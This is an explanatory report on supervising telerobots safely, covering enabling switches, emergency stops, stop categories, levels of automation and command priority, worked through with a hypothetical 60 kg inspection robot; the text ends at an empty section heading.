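# Supervising Telerobots Safely: Enabling Switches, Emergency Stops and the Responsible Human

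## What telerobots are and what it means to supervise one

A telerobot is a robot that a person directs from a distance and that does part of its work by itself. Telerobots are used where sending a person would be dangerous or too expensive, such as inside a reactor building, on the seabed, outside a space station or beside an unexploded bomb. The National Research Council's *Telerobotics* (1995), a survey of the field, also lists farms, mines and power lines. It explains that people stayed involved because robots of that time were not capable enough, and often nothing could replace human planning and dexterity in surroundings that had not been arranged for a machine.

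Most questions about supervising a telerobot arise even with an ordinary one. A hypothetical example is a 60 kg inspection robot that runs on tracks and carries an arm with a camera and a gripper. It drives at up to 1 m/s, a slow walking pace, through plant corridors that maintenance workers also use. The person directing it sits in another room and sees the corridor on a screen. At full speed the robot has about 30 joules of kinetic energy, less than a full toolbox dropped from waist height. But it can still trap an ankle against a wall, and its motors can keep pushing after contact.

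### Steering, supervising and leaving alone

In continuous manual teleoperation, each movement of the robot follows from a movement the operator's hand made a moment earlier. For example, the robot rolls forward while she holds a joystick forward and stops when she centres it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose definitions most of the field uses, described teleoperation in 1992 as "direct and continuous control". In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova interpret this phrase as requiring control in real time.

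Under supervisory control, the same operator marks a pressure gauge on a map and tells the robot to photograph it. The robot's computer plans the route, steers round a crate, raises the arm and sends back the picture. She can watch and interrupt, but she does not command each movement. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan compares this to a person directing a human subordinate. The operator sends goals, constraints and orders, and the robot reports its progress and difficulties and supplies raw sensor data on request. Sheridan also lists the human's functions, which matters for dividing up the work. Under full autonomy, the robot would make its rounds on a schedule and somebody would read the results in the morning.

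In *Superman*, a 1979 report on a supervisory system for undersea arms, Brooks and Sheridan distinguish direct control from supervisory control by the path the signals take. Under direct control, the operator's signals go straight to the remote machine and the sensor readings come straight back. Supervisory control puts two computers in the path, one beside the operator and one on the machine. The operator's computer usually sends a short coded instruction, which the remote computer interprets and carries out using its own sensors.

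Sheridan calls a machine a manually controlled teleoperator if the operator continuously controls all of its movements, and a telerobot if it has partial autonomy. The National Research Council reports this distinction but uses "telerobot" for any robot that a person controls at a distance, regardless of how much it does on its own. Sheridan's narrower usage is more helpful for safety because it reflects what happens when the operator does nothing. A manually driven robot with a spring-centred stick stops if she looks away and lets go, while a telerobot on its way to a gauge keeps going.

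In *Telerobotics*, Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues place direct control at one end of a spectrum and supervisory control at the other. Between them is "shared control", where the machine corrects or adds to the operator's commands. They note that working systems often combine parts of all three. The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), calls one such mixture "semi-autonomous mode" in its draft robotics vocabulary, ISO/DIS 8373. In this mode, a program and a person determine the motion at the same time, and either may override the other. For example, the person might override the program to steer, or the program might override the person to avoid a collision. The inspection robot might pass through several of these modes in one shift, and the operator needs to know which one she is in because letting go of the stick has different results in each.

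The standards also make the word "robot" depend on autonomy. The current vocabulary (ISO, 2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism "with a degree of autonomy", and the draft gives a teleoperated remote manipulator as an example of a "robotic device" rather than a robot. On that reading, a software update that added autonomy could turn the 60 kg machine from a device into a robot, but the change of name would not affect the harm to an ankle pinned against the wall.

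In this report, "operator" means the person who commands the robot, either by steering it or by giving it goals. Sheridan often calls someone who gives a robot goals a "supervisor", but EU machinery law gives that word a specific legal meaning, so this report uses it only in that sense.

### Why distance and deep water needed it

Remote handling began with direct control. In the 1940s, Raymond Goertz at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States built mechanically linked pairs of arms that let an operator outside a shielded cell handle radioactive material inside it. Electric drives soon replaced the linkages, and closed-circuit television replaced the viewing window. As Sheridan recounts, the operator could then be any distance away.

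Controlling a telerobot from far away introduces a delay. Operators who see the result of each movement seconds late cannot correct it smoothly, so they move a little, stop, and wait for the picture. Laboratory experiments had shown this problem by 1965, and it soon appeared on a real mission with the lunar lander Surveyor. In experiments that Brooks and Sheridan cite, a time delay made tasks take four or more times as long. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed a computer-controlled remote unit for work on the Moon and beyond, which would make limited decisions itself while people supervised it from Earth. NASA's Mars rovers work this way. Niemeyer and colleagues explain that signals to Mars take minutes, so people set the goal of a movement and the rover uses its own sensors to reach it.

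Undersea vehicles posed the same difficulty at much shorter range. Sending down divers or crewed submersibles put lives at risk, which was a reason to keep the operator on the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers might run such vehicles together. A cable to the surface is heavy and drags in the water. A sound link leaves the vehicle free to move, but Brooks and Sheridan estimated that the signal takes one second to travel 1,600 metres. The link also carries only about 30,000 bits per second in their example, so a coarse picture of 128 by 128 points would need another two seconds to assemble. An operator 1,600 metres above the vehicle would see the scene three seconds late, and her correction would take another second to arrive. Short coded instructions suit such a link far better than continuous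 steering.

All of this matters less for a robot one room away, where a working radio link adds only a fraction of a second of delay, but supervisory control still has advantages there. Sheridan points out that even without delay in the link, a machine may have to react faster than a distant person can to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. Brooks and Sheridan concluded from their experiments that even under the best conditions, with good visibility and no delay, computer help could improve on every form of manual control except one. In that form, the operator moves a "master" arm, which the remote arm copies, and feels the contact forces through it.

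### Permission to move

A robot that moves between instructions needs a way for people to allow or stop its movement, separate from the commands that tell it where to go. The two main devices for this are the enabling switch and the emergency stop, which are easy to confuse because both can stop the robot.

An enabling switch allows a robot to move only while a person holds the switch. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery, defines an enabling control device as an additional hand-operated device, used together with a start control, which "when continuously actuated, allows a machine to function" (ISO, 2025). Squeezing it lets other commands take effect but does not itself move the robot. The draft distinguishes it from a hold-to-run control, which starts a movement and sustains it for as long as someone holds the control. A spring-centred drive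 stick is a familiar example of a hold-to-run control. Either type can serve as a deadman's switch, an older and looser name for any control that stops a machine when the person holding it lets go.

An emergency stop, by contrast, allows the robot to operate until someone activates the stop. ISO defines it as a function initiated by a single human action and intended to avert or reduce harm to people, or damage to the machine or the work in progress.

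An enabling switch stops the robot if the operator faints, drops the handset or walks off, because the permission lapses. With only an emergency stop, the robot keeps going until someone presses the button. The advantage of an emergency stop is that someone other than the driver can press it. This could be a worker in the corridor who hits a red button on the robot's back, or a stop attendant, a person near the robot whose job is to watch it and press the stop. The draft vocabulary has no entry for a stop attendant. It defines an operator as someone designated to start, monitor and stop the robot, among other things, which combines duties that a site may want to give to different people.

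Under supervisory control, a held enabling switch is not good evidence that the operator is watching the robot. When she is steering, she tends to watch while she holds the switch, because the robot will soon hit something if she looks away. But when the robot drives itself for ten minutes at a time, she can keep holding the switch while looking at her phone.

Neither device determines what the robot should do once permission has gone. It should enter a safe state, the condition in which it does the least harm after a stop, given its surroundings. ISO's draft uses the phrase repeatedly but doesn't include it among its definitions. A definition would help, because the safe state changes with the surroundings. On a level floor, the inspection robot can stand still. On a ramp, it must also not slide, and if its arm is holding a heavy valve cover over somebody's feet, the arm must not go limp.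 Engineers classify stops by whether and when the power goes off, and the choice between them depends on cases like these. Underwater, there are more options. Brooks and Sheridan thought a vehicle that lost its link should be able to carry on with the task, stop, or return to the surface. Only the first two have a counterpart for a robot in a corridor.

### Three claims inside one principle

People who write rules for such robots often favor the principle that a human always observes the robot and answers for its safety. This principle contains three claims, each of which can be true while the others are false: someone is watching the robot, that person can stop it in time, and someone is accountable for its safety.

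Whether someone is watching is a fact about attention and view at a given moment. A roster that names an operator for the shift does not establish it. A test would be to place something unexpected in the corridor, a cone or a colleague, and see whether the operator reports it and how soon. The answer depends on the cameras as much as on the person. ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100 defines remote control as control from a location without visibility to the hazard zones, the spaces in or around a machine where it could hurt someone, so an operator in the next room has only what the equipment shows her. If the only camera faces forward and the robot reverses, she may stare at the screen throughout and still not be watching the worker behind it. (The terminology is unfinished. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the revision, lists it as a draft open to public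 comment until 14 September 2026, and the Italian site Certifico reproduces a version that has "indirect control" where the October 2025 draft has "remote control" as a heading.)

Stopping in time is a matter of distances. From the moment a hazard appears, the robot travels

*d* = *v* (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *b*

where *v* is its speed, *t*₁ the time the person takes to notice and act, *t*₂ the time the signal and the electronics take, and *b* the braking distance. Assume one second for the person, 0.3 seconds for the equipment and 0.2 metres of braking. At 1 m/s the inspection robot then covers 1.5 metres before it stands still. If a worker steps out of a doorway one metre ahead of it and does not get out of the way, an alert operator with a perfect button will watch the collision happen. At half the speed, with braking distance falling as the square of speed, the total drops to 0.7 metres and the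 same operator succeeds. A stopwatch and a tape measure can check all of this except *t*₁, which varies from person to person and from hour to hour.

Accountability is a separate question of who must answer for the decision to run the robot in that place, at that speed and with those people nearby, and whether that person had the knowledge and authority to refuse. One crude test is to ask the operator, the stop attendant and the plant manager separately, before the run, who is responsible for the robot's safety. If they give three different names, or each names one of the others, the claim that someone is accountable has failed, however attentive they all are. Goodrich and colleagues mention the ethical argument that keeping a human teleoperator in sensitive work, such as elder care and military robotics, brings moral accountability. That may be so, but making someone accountable does not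 shorten the robot's stopping distance, and that person may still be looking elsewhere or react half a second too late.

The difference between being accountable for a robot, being able to stop it and paying attention to it is clearest when the number of robots grows. Sheridan noted that many telerobots can be supervised from one command station. If the operator is given a second inspection robot in a second corridor, accountability need not change, because the same name can appear on both permits. One button could be wired to stop both machines at once. But she now has two corridors to watch, and while she looks at one, nobody may be watching the other.

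## Dividing the work between the operator and the robot

An operator watching two corridors depends on the robots to do part of the work, so somebody has to decide which part. In *Automation*, Sheridan divides the human's work into six functions: planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring what it does, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. Elsewhere he calls programming "teaching". Many accounts list only five functions because they include diagnosis in monitoring. Diagnosis is worth keeping separate because noticing that a robot has stopped is much easier than finding out why.

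Suppose the operator of the 60 kg inspection robot has to photograph eight gauges before noon. Planning means choosing the order, the route and the limits. She might decide that the robot must halve its speed past doorways, and that she will call off the run if the maintenance crew is still working on the ramp.

Teaching turns the plan into instructions that the robot's computer can carry out. According to Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a reprint of a 1985 review, these instructions typically have the robot take one action if it senses a certain pattern and another if it doesn't. For example, the robot stops if its scanner finds anything within a metre ahead, and otherwise continues to the next gauge. Sheridan also points out that a telerobot usually starts with little or no knowledge of which objects are which, so the operator may have to touch or point to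 them. If she types "gauge 7", the robot can't act on it until she has marked that gauge on the picture. Errors in teaching also last longer than errors in steering, because a wrong arm height in the program causes a bad movement at every gauge, while a slip of the joystick causes only one.

While the robot makes its rounds, she monitors it by comparing its progress with the plan, a job at which people's attention tends to fade. If something looks wrong, she has to diagnose it, which Sheridan says is hard in a complex system for several reasons. The failing part may not be in use, so no reading looks abnormal. For example, a worn parking brake on the inspection robot would show no symptoms on a level floor, and she would discover it on the ramp. An abnormal reading may also come from a fault somewhere else, or the operator may have too much to deal with.

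Intervening can mean stopping the robot, correcting its instructions or steering it by hand. Learning comes afterwards. For example, if glare spoils the picture of gauge 4 every sunny morning, somebody should notice the pattern and reschedule that picture for the afternoon. This only works if that person can change the plan or reach someone who can.

### Which loop is fast enough

The two computers in the signal path serve different functions. Sheridan calls the one beside the operator "human-interactive" and the one on the robot "task-interactive". With the operator, they form three nested loops.

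The innermost loop runs entirely on the robot and repeats many times a second. Its scanner detects a crate, its computer changes the steering, and the scanner measures the result. A second loop runs between the operator and the computer on her desk. She proposes a route, the computer draws it on the map or simulates it, and she changes it before the robot moves. The outermost loop passes through both computers and the link. The robot sends a picture, and the operator looks at it and sends a new instruction.

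Each function should go to a control loop that can complete it in time. In the earlier example, an alert operator needed 1.5 metres to stop the robot from 1 m/s, so she could not protect a worker who stepped out one metre ahead. Suppose the robot's scanner and motor controller can react in 0.1 seconds. With the same 0.2 metres of braking, the robot then stops in 0.3 metres. This is a strong reason to have the robot handle the stop, provided that the scanner can detect the worker. The operator, in the outermost loop, can decide whether to enter the corridor at all, since that decision is less urgent and she may know that a crew is due there at ten.

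### What waiting costs

If the link is slow, the outermost loop becomes expensive. An operator who moves the robot a little and waits for the picture before moving again spends, in total,

*T* = *M* + *n* × *τ*

where *M* is the time the robot spends moving, *n* is the number of moves and *τ* is the round-trip delay, the time for a command to reach the robot and its result to appear on her screen. Suppose she needs 12 small moves to bring the inspection robot's camera up to a gauge behind a pipe, over a link with a 3-second round trip. The waiting adds 12 × 3 = 36 seconds. If each move takes 2 seconds, a job that would take 24 seconds without delay takes a minute. Practice may help her to need fewer moves, but it cannot shorten the waits.

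Handing subtasks to the robot reduces *n*. The operator could give three instructions: drive to the gauge, raise the arm, and centre the dial and take the picture. She would then wait 9 seconds in total, saving 27. With a single instruction to photograph the gauge, she would wait 3 seconds and save 33.

A predictor display reduces the operator's waiting while still letting her steer. Sheridan describes one in which the computer draws a stick-figure arm over the delayed video and moves it as soon as the operator moves her control. She can check several moves against the drawing before she stops to wait for a real picture. If she stops after every four moves, she again waits only 9 seconds in total for the 12 moves. However, the drawing shows only what is in the computer's model, so it leaves out a ladder that somebody has just leaned against the pipe. Delayed force feedback is less helpful,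 because Sheridan reports that continuously feeding contact forces back to the hand on the control makes the system unstable when there is a delay.

The waits also had a safety function. The robot stood still while the operator looked at each of 12 new pictures, so it could make at most one short move before she saw the result. If she gives a single instruction for the whole job, she may see only the finished photograph. In Brooks and Sheridan's scheme, the remote computer deliberately passes on only the information that the operator needs for effective supervision, so somebody has to decide beforehand what she needs. If nobody thought of the arm scraping the pipe's insulation, the computer will not report it to her.

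Live video during the run only partly makes up for this. With a 3-second round trip, one second for her to react and 0.2 metres of braking, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 4.2 metres after a hazard appears before it stops. When longer instructions are sent over a slow link, the robot therefore has to do more of the stopping itself.

### Ten levels, and what a single number hides

Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible divisions of work on a scale of ten levels, which later writers have often copied and reworded. The table paraphrases the levels and applies them to the inspection robot.

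| Level | Division of work | On the inspection round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out | She chooses the gauge, route and camera angle |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options | It shows her the possible routes |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which she need not follow | It highlights one route |
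| 4 | The computer selects an action, and she may or may not take it | It presents one route, which she may use or ignore |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if she approves | The robot waits for her click |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs her in time to stop it | The robot leaves in ten seconds unless she objects |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells her what it did | The photograph arrives with a record of the route |
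| 8 | It tells her only if she asks | The record stays on the robot until she requests it |
| 9 | It tells her only if it determines that she should know | She hears about a blocked route but not a detour |
| 10 | It determines whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell her | It may skip a gauge without a report |

For safety, the biggest change is between levels 5 and 6. If the operator faints, the robot still starts its next action at level 6, but not at level 5. An emergency stop differs from an enabling switch in the same way.

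The scale's weakness is that two robots with the same number can leave their operators with very different work. The number describes who chooses the action but gives very little information about who gathered the facts or interpreted them. For example, two inspection robots at level 5 both wait for approval. One sends its operator the raw camera picture, and she checks the corridor before approving a route. The other analyses the picture itself and shows its operator a green light marked "clear", so she is approving a judgement that she cannot check.

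Sheridan helped to answer this criticism in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The robot with the green light is highly automated in analysis but only moderately automated in selection. If its analysis is wrong, the approval that follows offers little protection.

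Four ratings are better than one, but they still don't specify which command takes priority in a conflict or how control is transferred. Designers can still use the scale to work out what happens if the operator does nothing, as long as they do so separately for each subtask. For example, the inspection robot might need approval to enter a corridor (level 5) but stop for obstacles by itself and report each stop (level 7).

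### What happened when people tried it

The SUPERMAN experiments, which Brooks and Sheridan reported in *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, compared supervisory control with manual control on a real six-jointed manipulator arm connected to a computer. The operators saw the arm only on television, through one camera or two. They had six tasks: fetching a tool from a rack, returning it, removing a nut, sorting 13 samples into two buckets, opening or closing a valve, and digging.

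Each operator did the tasks under four kinds of manual control. The simplest used switches that moved the arm at a fixed rate, and another used a joystick that varied the rate. In the other two, the remote arm copied the movements of a master arm in the operator's hand, with or without force feedback. Under supervisory control, the operator did only the part of each task that depended on information the computer did not have in advance. To remove a nut, for example, she placed the arm's hand on it and signalled the computer, which turned the nut, pulled back to test whether it was free, and repeated this until it was.

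The full design would have required 1,120 runs. Brooks and Sheridan cut this to 680 because the computer always took the same time over some parts of the work. Only the master arm with force feedback was faster than supervisory control, by a small margin, and it produced more errors. The computer needed time to calculate paths and process sensor readings, and it followed rigid paths, while people blended one movement into the next.

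The gains were largest for fetching and returning the tool, which the operator started with one button. They were smaller where she first had to position the arm by hand, because that step was no faster than before. Untrained operators gained more than trained ones. Supervisory control had lower error rates throughout, but it introduced a new kind of error. In the sorting task, people occasionally pressed the wrong button, and the computer carried the sample to the wrong bucket. On some tasks, operators made fewer errors with the awkward switches than with the joystick. Brooks and Sheridan attributed this partly to people taking more care when each movement needed thought.

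The study had seven subjects, but only three of them did each of the first four tasks, and only Brooks did the valve and the digging. He had built the system and had over 200 hours of practice on manipulators. The observation that supervisory control was less tiring was made afterward, based on people having asked for rests between manual runs but not between supervisory ones. The results are good evidence that handing over subtasks can save time and reduce errors when the automation works, but the experiments did not test what happens when it fails.

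In *Design of Automation for Telerobots*, Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) tested several levels of automation on a simulated telerobot that handled nuclear materials. They compared performance during normal running and after automation failures, when people had to take over. Higher levels of automation improved performance in normal running, but people coped better with failures when they had been working at lower levels. A simulation cannot reproduce the stakes of handling real nuclear material, but the pattern is plausible because someone who has just been doing part of the job knows where the arm is and what it was about to do.

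A designer can estimate the trade-off in time. Suppose a higher level of automation saves 27 seconds per gauge but adds ten minutes to each recovery, because the operator first has to work out what happened. The higher level saves time only if fewer than 27/600 of the jobs fail, or about one in 22. This calculation leaves out harm. If a slow recovery could leave somebody trapped under the arm, the acceptable failure rate is much lower, however much time the automation saves.

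### When two commands conflict

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where the person and the computer act at the same time, and trading it, where they take turns. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A topology of shared control systems*, argue that trading can be preferable when the person has enough time to get back into the task and respond. The person can then attend to something else, as long as the machine detects every situation that needs human intervention and alerts them in time. Abbink and colleagues expect sharing to be safest where conditions can quickly go beyond what the designers envisioned, but they acknowledge that solid evidence for its advantages over trading is lacking, since researchers had usually compared it with manual control.

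Under either arrangement, the robot can receive conflicting commands at about the same time. For example, the operator may tell it to go forward while a technician beside it pulls a local joystick back. If the designer has not decided which command takes priority, the outcome may depend on which message arrived last.

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, give a clear ranking for a teleoperated wheelchair, on which a person sits while somebody elsewhere drives. From highest to lowest, it runs:

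1. An emergency-stop button within reach of the occupant or an attendant.
2. An on-board safety monitor, which uses the chair's sensors and may only stop it.
3. The occupant's joystick, which suppresses remote commands immediately and for a set period afterwards.
4. The remote operator's commands, which count only while they are fresh.

The monitor may halt the chair, apply the brake and alert the remote operator, but it may never start, resume or steer a movement. A false reading from a faulty sensor can therefore strand the chair, which may be unpleasant or even dangerous in the middle of a road, but it cannot make the chair drive into someone.

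Separating stop commands from movement commands also simplifies the ranking. Two stop commands do not conflict, so the chair stops whether the button or the monitor ranks higher. Their order matters only when one of them clears. If the monitor detects an open path but the button is still down, the chair must stay still. The ranking is mainly needed to decide between the two people who can request movement. Chandra and colleagues favor the occupant, whose body is at risk.

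For the inspection robot, a similar ranking would put any emergency stop first, followed by the robot's own stop-only monitor, a trained technician beside the robot, the operator in the next room, and the stored program. The technician would rank above the operator because the technician sees the corridor directly and has no link delay. The operator's screen should show when the technician has control. Otherwise, when the robot doesn't respond to her commands, it will look to her as if the link is broken.

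Abbink and colleagues recommend that in a conflict, the robot should give the human the time and ability to influence its actions, which is a reason not to rank a monitor above people. A monitor that can overrule the occupant may trap her in front of an obstacle she knows is harmless, such as a curtain. Chandra and colleagues partly avoid this by triggering the stop only for obstacles within 50 cm in the direction of travel, which should leave her free to back away. That seems a reasonable compromise for a slow vehicle if the monitor does not raise too many false alarms.

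It is still unknown whether it would. Chandra and colleagues tested a small chassis with hobby-grade motors, not a commercial wheelchair, and they have specified most of the responses to faults but not implemented them. They recorded 2,025 laser scans, some through mist, dust or a film over the sensor, and the scanner never lost its whole forward view. But their test for nearby objects was positive in all 1,878 scans with a target and all 147 without one, because the walls and furniture were close enough to trigger it. The test used a longer range than the proposed 50 cm, so it does not show that the monitor would stop the chair constantly, but it is still unclear whether the monitor can tell when to stop. The scanner also covers only one horizontal plane, so it would miss a downward step or an overhanging shelf.

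### Approval between steps

Besides ranking conflicting commands, a designer can make the robot wait for a command before each stage of a job. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) describe such a system, which they built for joining pipes where people cannot safely go. The robot approaches the bolt, identifies its position, couples its driver to it, tightens it, turns back slightly to free the driver, and withdraws. After each step, the operator checks the result and decides whether to continue, repeat the step or take over by hand.

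Each gate is at level 5 on the ten-level scale. The gates bring back some of the waiting that automation removed. Over a link with a 3-second delay, six approvals would add at least 18 seconds. But the gates give the operator a fresh look at the robot while it stands still, at the points where an error would spoil the next step.

However, a gate works only if the operator notices the error. In one test, Pagliara and colleagues gave the robot a bolt position that was wrong by 42.6 mm and assumed that the operator had approved it. The operator noticed the error on camera only while the arm was moving to the wrong place, then stopped it and completed the coupling by hand. Because the experimenters planned the missed error, the test doesn't measure how often people miss errors, but it does show why the operator has to be able to stop the robot during a step as well as between steps.

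Some errors happen too fast for an operator's approval to prevent them. In 40 trials with the driver and bolt misaligned, the average peak force was 163 newtons with a rigid arm and 50 newtons with an arm whose controller yielded to contact. The rigid arm triggered its safety stop in all 20 of its trials and needed a manual reset each time, while the yielding arm never did. The robot's innermost loop should control contact force, and the operator can only decide whether the robot should attempt the contact.

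Pagliara and colleagues also simulated a broken bolt driver and had an operator tighten the bolt by steering the whole arm, which worked in 19 of 20 trials. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 75% to almost 100%. All the trials used the same experienced operator on a fast local network. In the one failure, the arm collided with itself without the operator realising. The screen showed the arm's full posture, but the operator also had to follow the camera, the forces and the torque reading. Displaying a hazard therefore does not settle who is responsible for watching for it.

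Taking over by hand can be dangerous because the computer may have moved the arm to a completely different position from the operator's control. If the arm suddenly copied the control, it would jump. The bolting system has the operator match the angle of her control to the bolt driver's before it connects them. SUPERMAN had a separate "takeover" state for this problem. The inspection robot's controller could ignore the drive stick until the operator centres it.

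### Checking that every function has a holder

The designer can now write down who does what. The list for the inspection robot might look like this, with the names of the people on shift instead of their roles.

| Function | Holder | If the holder is absent or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the round and its limits | Operator | The round does not start |
| Teaching routes and gauge positions | Operator | The robot uses only routes that someone has tested |
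| Monitoring the corridor | Operator, by camera | Stop attendant in the corridor |
| Stopping for a person close ahead | On-board monitor | Stop attendant, if near enough to act in time |
| Diagnosing a fault | Maintenance technician | The robot stays stopped |
| Taking manual control | Operator | Technician with the local control |
| Allowing movement after a stop | Operator, after checking the cause | The robot stays stopped |
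| Learning from the logs | Maintenance planner, weekly | The plant manager appoints someone else |

"The operator or the robot" is not an acceptable entry for the holder of a function, because each may be relying on the other. "The team" has the same problem. If the holder is a device, the list should also name the person who tests it. Each person who holds a function should be able to say what they would see or hear when it is needed, and what they would then do. If the maintenance planner has never received a log, nobody is performing the function listed under the planner's name.

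The check should cover particular minutes as well as the whole shift. At 12:15, the operator may be at lunch while the robot finishes its round. If she also supervises a robot in another corridor, she is listed as monitoring both during the same minutes. The designer then has to add a person, run the robots at different times, or show that one can safely go unwatched while she watches the other.

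## Choosing what the robot does when it is stopped

The list of functions shows who may stop the inspection robot, but the designer also has to decide what its motors and brakes should do next. This decision comes before choosing a switch, because a switch only sends a signal. The same red button could cut the power, or make the robot brake, sit down or back away.

Cutting the power is the right way to stop a bench saw, but it can create new hazards with a robot. An arm that needs its motors to hold up a load will drop the load. An arm with brakes that lock when the power goes may keep a worker pinned against a wall. A legged robot falls over, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall could be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A 70 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, roughly 18 times the energy of the inspection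 robot at full speed.

### Three categories of stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines:

- **Category 0:** the power to the motors goes off at once, and brakes or friction bring the machine to rest.
- **Category 1:** the motors slow the machine under control, and their power goes off once it is still.
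- **Category 2:** the motors slow the machine under control and keep their power afterwards, so they can hold a position.

ISO 13850, the emergency stop standard, allows stop categories 0 and 1 but not category 2. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a software fault or a stray command could set the machine moving again, perhaps after somebody has reached in to help. Category 2 is better suited to planned pauses, during which a separate safety function checks that the robot stays still. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the standard for industrial robot applications, covers this "monitored standstill" in its own clause.

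Suppose the inspection robot's tracks and arm joints have spring brakes that engage when the power is cut. From 1 m/s, its motors can stop it in 0.4 seconds, over 0.2 metres, and we assume the brakes need the same distance. A category 1 stop relies on the controller to slow the robot, but a faulty controller may be the reason somebody pressed the button. A separate timer should therefore cut the power after, say, 0.5 seconds, whether or not the robot has stopped. If the controller fails to slow the robot from 1 m/s, it travels 0.5 metres before the timer cuts the power and another 0.2 metres while the brakes stop it, for a total of 0.7 metres, compared with 0.2 metres in a category 0 stop.

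Without mechanical brakes, category 0 loses this advantage. If friction alone slowed the robot at 1 m/s², it would coast for 0.5 metres.

### Three questions for every posture

The designer can choose a stop in five steps:

1. List the postures, loads and places the robot may be in, including the awkward moments between them.
2. For each, ask what would happen to the people nearby if the power went, if the robot held its position, and if it retreated.
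3. Where losing power would be dangerous, change the robot or forbid the posture. Batteries fail too, and nobody chooses when.
4. From the responses that remain, choose one that is acceptable in every situation, if there is one. Otherwise the robot has to sense which situation it is in, and the sensor may be wrong.
5. Test the choice by stopping the robot partway through its work.

For the last step, *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends withdrawing a robot's authorization at random points and comparing its response with the approved plan. Random timing is useful because engineers tend to test a stop when the robot is in a tidy position, and stopping mid-action can create its own risks.

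For the inspection robot, the answers might look like this:

| Situation | If the power goes | If it holds position | If it retreats | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level floor, arm folded | The brakes stop it | It stands still, but a fault could move it | It may hit somebody behind it | Category 1 |
| Level floor, valve cover in the gripper | The arm locks, but the gripper may open | It keeps its grip | It may carry the cover over somebody | Category 1, with a gripper that stays shut without power |
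| Stairs, arm folded | The brakes must resist the slope | The motors may overheat or drain the battery | It may slip or hit somebody | Category 1 |
| Stairs, arm raised | Hard braking may tip it over | It may be unstable | It may tip over | Forbid this posture |
| Arm against a person | The brakes lock the arm in place | The motors may keep pushing | The pressure eases, unless somebody is behind the arm | The arm gives way, then the power goes off |

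On level ground, almost any stop is acceptable, including category 0. Category 1 is gentler and is the better choice elsewhere.

Stopping is harder on stairs, because on a 35-degree flight gravity pulls the 60 kg robot downhill with about 340 newtons. The brakes must hold at least that much, and the tracks must grip the steps. If the robot slid 2 metres down the stairs, it could have up to 675 joules of kinetic energy, more than 20 times what it has at full speed on the level. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from early 2027, requires self-propelled machinery to slow down, stop and stay put safely at all permitted loads, speeds and gradients, so a manufacturer that allows the robot on stairs needs brakes that work there.

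Braking too hard on the way down can tip the robot forwards. It keeps its tracks on the steps as long as

*a* < *g* (*l* cos *θ* / *h* − sin *θ*)

where *a* is the deceleration, *g* is 9.81 m/s², *θ* is the angle of the stairs, *h* is the height of the centre of mass above the steps, and *l* is its distance from the lower end of the tracks, measured along the slope. If *l* is 0.3 metres and *h* is 0.25 metres with the arm folded, the limit is 4.0 m/s². The robot's normal braking, at 2.5 m/s², is well within it. If raising the arm increases *h* to 0.35 metres, the limit falls to 1.3 m/s², and normal braking would start to tip the robot over.

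A sensible rule is to fold the arm before the robot reaches the stairs and drive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The robot then has at most 1.2 joules of kinetic energy, and tipping it over its front edge would take about 8 joules, so even brakes that lock instantly should not topple it.

A stopped arm can hold either its last target or its actual position, and the difference matters when the arm is pressing on a person. Many arm controllers push harder the further the arm is from its target. If the target is 5 cm beyond the worker's chest and the arm pushes with 2,000 newtons per metre of error, holding that target means pressing with 100 newtons. The stop should at least replace the old target with the arm's actual position.

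It would be better for the arm to carry its own weight but give way when the worker pushes it. After about a second, by which time the worker should be free, the power goes off and the brakes lock. EU machinery law allows this, since an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary. If the arm cannot sense contact, the designer has to limit its force or keep people out of its reach.

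### Sitting down before the power goes

Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, has two kinds of stop. The company's *E-Stop Service* defines CUT, which removes power from the actuators immediately, and SETTLE_THEN_CUT, which makes the robot try to stop and sit down first. These correspond to categories 0 and 1. A third setting, NONE, allows the actuators to have power but does not turn them on. The company's *Robot Services* warns that an abrupt cut makes Spot drop, and recommends sitting it down first where possible.

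A robot with a damaged leg may fail to sit down, and a robot standing over somebody would sit on them. Technicians can also make Spot drop by accident if they change the stop settings while it is standing, because setting a new stop configuration has the same effect as CUT.

Agility Robotics had a similar problem with Digit, its two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Its *Built for the Real World* recounts that the company first relied on a remote emergency stop, then added a safety controller outside the robot. Digit would fall if communication with that controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has stopped safely, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

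Agility still kept these robots behind physical barriers. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 uses sensors to detect people nearby and can stop or sit to avoid a collision. However, a controlled stop does not protect someone standing next to a robot that has just tripped. The article also says that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels.

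### Holding the arms and freeing the base

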